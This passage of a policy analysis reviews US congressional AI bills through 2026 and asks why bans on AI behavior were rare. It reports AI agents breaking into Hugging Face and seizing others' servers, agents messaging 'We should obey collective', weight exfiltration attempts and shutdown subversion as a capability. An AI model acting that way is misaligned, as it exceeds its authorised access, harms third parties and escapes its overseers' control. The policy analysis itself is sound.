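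The Senate dropped a motion to take up its defense bill on July 23, according to BillTrack50. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but only the committee had approved the Senate's, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging lawmakers on October 22 to include strong limits. Negotiators could still drop the nuclear ban when they merge the two versions.

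Slotkin's separate bill has advanced less. Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, still listed it in committee at the end of August. The table compares its nuclear clause with the others.

| Text | What it covers | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review (2022) | A human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions | Pentagon policy, which an administration can replace |
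| Block Nuclear Launch Act (2023) | Money to use an autonomous system for launch or targeting without meaningful human control | Expired in January 2025 |
| Section 1638 (2024) | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards | Law, but only a statement of policy |
| AI Guardrails Act (March 2026) | AI for executing a launch or detonation | Referred to a Senate committee |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (June 2026) | AI for selecting targets or executing a launch or detonation | Referred to a Senate committee |
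| Senate draft of the 2027 defense bill (June 2026) | AI for any decision to launch or detonate | Approved by committee in June |

### Chatbots and children

Bans on military uses leave AI companies free to sell the same model to everyone else, but Congress has also regulated some private uses. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Websites must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law does not require developers of image generators to change their products.

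Hawley introduced the GUARD Act (S. 3062) in October 2025, with Blumenthal among its cosponsors, a few weeks after parents told a Senate hearing that chatbots had encouraged their children to harm themselves. As introduced, the bill would require companies that make or offer chatbots to verify their users' ages and keep anyone under 18 away from AI companions, which are chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional relationships or therapy.

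Like the proposed ban on toys containing chatbots, the ban on companions would apply even to a chatbot that had never said anything harmful, because it restricts who may use the product. It would also require adults to prove their age before using an ordinary chatbot, which might mean handing over identity documents or other personal data.

Other clauses are much closer to a behavioral red line because they depend on what the chatbot says. Every chatbot would have to tell users at the start of a conversation, and again every 30 minutes, that it is not human. Companies would also have to program it not to claim to be human when a user asks. Russell had asked for much the same thing in his spoken testimony.

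The rule against claiming to be human would apply whatever the user intended. Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot to play a detective in a story, then asks whether it is a real person. The chatbot would have to drop the role and answer truthfully. A regulator could check for compliance by reading the transcript, without investigating the model's goals or the company's state of mind. The developer would find it harder to ensure that the model complied in every conversation, especially with users trying to confuse it.

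The bill would make it a crime for a company to design, develop or offer a chatbot if it knew, or recklessly disregarded, that the chatbot posed a risk of inducing minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A similar clause covers chatbots that encourage suicide, self-injury or imminent violence. The maximum fine would be $100,000 for each offense.

The wording of the sexual content clause could be hard to apply, because almost any general-purpose chatbot poses some risk that a determined user will get around its safeguards. A court would have to decide how much risk was too much. The clause on suicide and violence is clearer, since it covers chatbots that encourage these things. Under either clause, the prosecutor would also have to prove what the company knew or ignored.

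A company might therefore escape punishment for a harmful conversation that nobody could have expected. If it learned of the problem and kept offering the same chatbot, its defense would be much weaker. This could push a company to repair or withdraw the chatbot, though the bill would not require an official recall or proof that the problem would never return. For a large company, the fine might matter little unless a court treated each conversation as a separate offense.

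Congress could use the same structure for break-ins by making it a crime to offer an AI agent while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it enters other people's computers without permission. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the company intended a particular intrusion, as they must under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, where proving intent is the main obstacle. A company might not be punished for an unexpected first break-in, but it would take a serious legal risk if it discovered the break-in and kept selling the agent without fixing it.

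## Why bans on AI behavior were rare

Most AI bills in Congress deal with testing, reporting or shutdown, and the few bans mostly restrict how people use AI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to banning dangerous systems themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it on September 23, 2026. The table compares it with ten other texts.

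| Text | What it forbids | What triggers action | Who decides | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Deploying a frontier model before a federal review | Weak safeguards against weapons and cyber threats | New office in the Commerce Department | Apparently, a blocked release | Expired in January 2025 |
| Section 1638 of the 2025 defense law (2024) | Nothing; it states a policy on nuclear safeguards | None | Pentagon | None in the section | Law |
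| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Deploying a model without joining federal tests | Refusal to take part or supply material | Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day | Senate committee |
| GUARD Act (2025) | AI companions for minors; chatbots that claim to be human | A violation; some clauses require knowledge or recklessness | Prosecutors and courts | Fines of up to $100,000 per offense | Introduced |
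| AI Children's Toy Safety Act (2026) | Toys that contain AI chatbots | Making, importing or selling one | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Penalties under product safety law | Introduced |
| Senate draft of the 2027 defense bill (2026) | AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon | Such a use | Pentagon | The use becomes unlawful | Approved by committee |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (2026) | Failing to report on time | Listed dangerous activity | Commerce Department | Fines of up to $2 million | Introduced |
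| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Running a covered system without an off switch | A covered incident | Department of Homeland Security | Shutdown or a milder order; up to $20 million a day for defiance | House committee |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Breaking the company's own safety framework | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Temporary suspension; up to $10 million a day for defiance | House committees |
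| AI Emergency Button Act (2026) | Selling an advanced model without a kill switch | The developer's own judgment | Developer | The developer shuts the model down | Blocked in the Senate |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Developing or deploying superintelligence | What a system is able to do | New Department of AI | Destruction of the system, dissolution of the company, up to 20 years in prison | Introduced |

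### The superintelligence ban

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the Sanders bill defines a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or if it could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

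Developers would also have to stop work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in the AI Risk Evaluation Act and the FRONTIER Act. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, any company that built or sold such systems would need a charter from the department.

Some of the bill resembles Russell's list. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. But Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to monitor, so it is unclear whether a system that could modify itself would be illegal.

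*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office of the plan as it stood on September 3, comes closer to Russell's ban on break-ins. Under the plan, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorized cyberattacks. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which goes further than a recall. The summary does not mention self-replication.

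Like the test Altman proposed in 2023, these clauses apply to what a system can do, not only to what it has done. It might be hard to remove a model's ability to break into computers without also removing useful skills, because a model that can run an authorized penetration test can usually run an unauthorized one.

### Bans on what chatbots may say

Steptoe's August 2026 tracker of selected bills, which predates the Sanders bill, lists no ban on self-replication or break-ins among its bills on consumer protection or AI developers.

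The lists do include several bans on what chatbots may say. A bill from Rep. Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, would bar companies from providing chatbot answers that imply a professional license the provider does not have. The CHAT Act 2.0, from Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Andy Kim of New Jersey, would require companies to prevent companion chatbots from encouraging physical harm or misleading a minor into believing they are human. These are behavioral red lines because what the chatbot says is the violation, regardless of what the user wanted.

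The House has passed the KIDS Act, a package of children's online safety rules that would require chatbots to tell minors they are talking to an AI system. This disclosure requirement is much easier to meet than a ban on harmful answers.

Members of Congress clearly do not object to every ban on AI behavior, since they would forbid a chatbot to pose as a doctor. It is unclear why they would not also forbid an AI agent to hack into a hospital.

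Explaining why bans were rare requires separating the bills members introduced from the bills Congress passed. A bill needs only one sponsor, so opposition from party leaders or the White House could not have stopped a member from introducing a ban on self-replication. That opposition could have stopped the ban from passing, but it could also have stopped the milder bills.

### Definitions

Rand Paul came close to arguing that the rules were too hard to define when he called Kennedy's kill switch requirement open-ended. The Sanders bill had a similar problem with its definition of superintelligence. The September 3 summary included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. By September 23, the definition required a system to exceed them, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The sponsors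 may have changed the wording because leading models can match people at many tasks, so the earlier version might have outlawed products already on sale.

Difficulty defining the banned behavior was probably not the main reason bans were rare. Sanders and Casar introduced their ban even though lawyers could argue for years about what counts as "most cognitive tasks," and Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a testing bill with a very broad definition of losing control. Unauthorized copying is much easier to define than superintelligence or loss of control, so if definitions had been the main obstacle, members should have banned copying first.

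### Proof of compliance

A ban that required proof before release would probably have stopped every frontier model, because no developer could have supplied it. This probably deterred sponsors, but the evidence is indirect and comes from looking at who did write a ban.

Sanders wants to stop the most advanced development. "You hit the brakes," he said of a race toward a cliff. In March 2026 he had introduced a bill, U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), that would halt data center construction until Congress passed AI safeguards. He would have little objection to a ban that no frontier developer could satisfy. Members who wanted development to continue wrote testing, reporting and shutdown bills instead.

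The reaction to the Sanders bill fits this explanation. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the Kill Switch Act, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

However, a ban does not have to require proof in advance. Russell's first proposal, in July 2023, relied mainly on withdrawing systems after a violation. The chatbot bills also forbid certain statements, though no developer can guarantee that its chatbot will never make them. Under the CHAT Act 2.0, the Federal Trade Commission and the states would enforce the rules, so a company could presumably fix its chatbot and keep selling it, but Russell's rule would take the product off the market, possibly permanently.

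Bans were probably rare more because that penalty is so harsh than because compliance is difficult. A bill could instead fine companies for break-ins and let them keep selling their products, but none of the bills in the table does this.

### Who would enforce a ban

At the July 2023 hearing, Blumenthal said he had concluded that "we need some kind of regulatory agency", and Russell said there was no doubt about it. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) also quotes Blumenthal describing a "self-replicating" device as one of the scary prospects he had heard about. So he knew about the danger that September, when he and Hawley published a licensing framework that did not ban self-replication. They may have expected the licensing body to decide what to forbid.

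Congress never created that body, and the White House has since opposed the idea. In September 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios hosted a meeting of the G20, a group of major economies. All the members endorsed principles that advise against new regulators specifically for AI, according to the news site Forkast.

Most sponsors did not need a new agency. They gave the work to the Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security departments, and sponsors of chatbot bills relied on the Federal Trade Commission. The Commerce Department already had a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Great American AI Act would have established by statute, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office. Sanders and Casar thought a new department was necessary and wrote one into their bill.

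The lack of an agency explains why licensing failed better than it explains why bans were rare. Licensing requires permanent staff to review each model before release, but the Justice Department could enforce a ban on models breaking into computers in court, as it already enforces the law against hacking. The department would still need technical experts to establish what a model had done, but it could hire them or borrow them from another department.

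### The White House and China

President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. When the Kill Switch Act was introduced, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, noted that the Trump administration had also argued that heavy restrictions could hurt American competitiveness.

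Trump's opposition gives Congress a practical reason not to spend time on a ban. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that he said before the November elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Democrats won both chambers, so from January they can pass a bill that Republicans oppose, if they can end debate in the Senate. They would still need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

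The argument about China is strongest against the Sanders pause, because Chinese companies could keep training larger models while American companies waited. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and that the United States could do something similar now. His bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the domestic pause would take effect without them.

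The argument about falling behind China is much weaker against a ban on AI agents breaking into computers. Such a ban would make an American company fall behind only if the company had to stop developing or selling its best models to comply. The argument's strength therefore depends on how hard it is to comply and what happens after a violation.

### What the companies wanted

The companies' public statements changed over time. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, but in 2025 he wanted rules that would not slow the industry down. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the industry must slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never seen an industry ask for regulation like this.

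The Senate failed to pass even Kennedy's kill switch bill four days after Amodei's statement supporting a slowdown, so industry opposition cannot fully explain why bans were rare. But supporting a slowdown does not mean supporting a ban or a recall, and Anthropic had objected strongly in June when the government's order took its models off the market.

AI companies have also promised to stop in some circumstances. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if a system became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. Sanders and Casar presented their bill as a way to hold the companies to these promises. Companies interpret their own promises, but the new department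 would decide whether a system had broken the law.

Several AI company employees went further than their employers and endorsed the Sanders bill. According to Cappelletti, they included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Their support shows that some people who understand the technology think a ban is reasonable, though their companies might still reject one.

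Lobbying records are weak evidence of why bans on AI behavior were rare. In federal lobbying reports, companies list the bills they lobbied on but do not have to state their position. Companies also had little reason to lobby against a ban on self-replication, because nobody had introduced one.

Congress has sometimes rejected what the technology industry wanted. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Much of the industry had supported the moratorium. But the vote left existing law unchanged, which is also the outcome that benefits opponents of a federal ban. Industry pressure can therefore be much more effective at blocking a new ban than it was at passing the moratorium.

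### Waiting for evidence

The clearest written reason for delay is in Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, because one of its stated purposes is to base regulation on test results. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed the same kind of Energy Department program in a package that also covers children's safety online. The program would collect data on how likely incidents such as loss of control are, according to her office. Representative Brad Sherman also asked for research, arguing in his office's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* that a country spending trillions on defense against China and Russia could spend a few million on it.

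Paul wanted Congress to learn more before imposing even a kill switch. He warned that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*.

But the same senators did not always wait for data. A few weeks after the testing bill, Hawley introduced the GUARD Act with Blumenthal's support. It would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal fines without first setting up a testing program. The senators evidently thought parents' testimony and other evidence about chatbots justified immediate rules.

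Congress also did not hurry to collect the data. U.S. Congress records list the testing bill's latest action as its referral to committee on September 29, 2025. Hawley and Blumenthal may have written a testing bill because they wanted evidence, but that does not explain why their colleagues left it in committee.

### Relying on existing law

The administration has argued for using existing laws. The G20 principles recommend applying the rules of each sector, and Forkast quotes Kratsios as saying policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem". Trump's June 2026 order to prioritize hacking cases involving AI took the same approach.

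That month, however, the administration also showed how poorly existing law can fit. The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models, in a way that lawyers called unprecedented. The hacking law also depends on human intent, so it may not cover a break-in that nobody intended. An agent that copied itself to a rented server might not commit any crime, because the server's owner had agreed to the rental.

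Some lawmakers also considered existing liability law inadequate, but they wanted to change it in opposite directions. Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act would make it easier to sue over harm from AI systems. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would protect some developers from civil lawsuits if they met certain conditions, according to Steptoe.

### July 2026 as a test

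Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, offered a simpler explanation in September 2026. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," he said, according to Stanciuc. The break-in at Hugging Face seemed likely to be one. If bans had been rare mainly because there had been no vivid incident, some should have appeared soon after the break-in.

Lieu and Moran introduced their shutdown bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but had probably written most of it earlier. Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban about six weeks after the disclosure, citing the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and quoting messages between OpenAI's agents, including "We should obey collective." But Sanders had already demanded limits on AI development before the break-in, so he might have proposed a ban without it.

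The break-in led to one proposed ban, which covered superintelligence in general rather than breaking into computers specifically. None of the new bills passed. Cappelletti wrote that the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

Bans were rare partly because Congress had little time. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed unfinished work such as election security and a budget, then asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" The crowded agenda explains why bills did not pass in the weeks before an election, but a member could still have introduced a short bill banning AI break-ins.

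Bans may also have been rare because members of Congress respond more readily to identifiable victims than to a serious security failure, though this is a guess from only two cases. In the Hugging Face incident, the company lost data and had to rebuild machines, but nobody died. By contrast, Hawley introduced the GUARD Act within weeks of the parents' testimony about their children.

Self-replication has had no comparable public incident. No company has disclosed that a model copied its weights to a stranger's computer without instructions. According to Giella, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates dismissed the kill switch debate because AI systems did not yet "autonomously grab computers" in a way that made them impossible to shut down. He preferred mandatory monitoring. OpenAI's agents had taken control of other people's servers, although OpenAI was able to stop them. Gates was more accurate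 about copies that nobody can shut down. No such case has been disclosed, which may help explain why self-replication has received less attention than hacking.

### How the nuclear ban differed

The ban on AI nuclear launches attracted support from both parties even though no AI system had ever launched a nuclear weapon, so a ban does not require an alarming incident. It also helped that the ban applied only to the government, mostly restated Pentagon policy, cost AI companies almost nothing, and could be added to a defense bill that Congress passes every year.

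Some of these advantages mattered more than others, since a ban can become law without being limited to the government. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, and Trump signed it, even though it binds private people and websites. But the Act also left AI developers free to keep selling the same image generators.

It is also not enough for a ban to bind only the government. Limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance would also apply mainly to the Pentagon, but the Senate committee's versions are looser than the strictest proposals. The Pentagon had fought to keep its options open on both in its dispute with Anthropic. It had already promised to keep a human involved in nuclear launches, so the nuclear ban required it to give up very little.

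AI provisions were easier to pass as part of the yearly defense bill, but they were not necessarily strong. In 2024, Congress used the bill only for a nonbinding statement of policy on nuclear safeguards, and Sherman's 2026 amendment on self-replication was also nonbinding. A member could have proposed a binding ban through the defense bill, though party leaders and committee chairs could have kept the ban out.

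The best explanation for the difference is probably how much each ban required people to give up. In each successful or nearly successful case, the people who had to obey the ban gave up little that they wanted to keep, while under Russell's rule a company could lose its main product. This is an inference from a handful of bills, and the sponsors have mostly explained their choices in terms of safety, evidence or fairness.

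Congress could start with an easier ban on AI behavior by limiting it to models the government buys. It could forbid the Pentagon to keep using a model that had copied itself or broken into a computer without permission, until the developer fixed the cause. The rule would bind only the government and fit naturally in the defense bill. Gillibrand's proposal would go part of the way by requiring Pentagon suppliers to report a model's attempts to exfiltrate its weights.

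A developer could still sell the model to everyone else, so this would be much weaker than Russell's recall. It would also be a risk for the Pentagon, because military units could suddenly lose their best model, as some cyber defenders did in June 2026.
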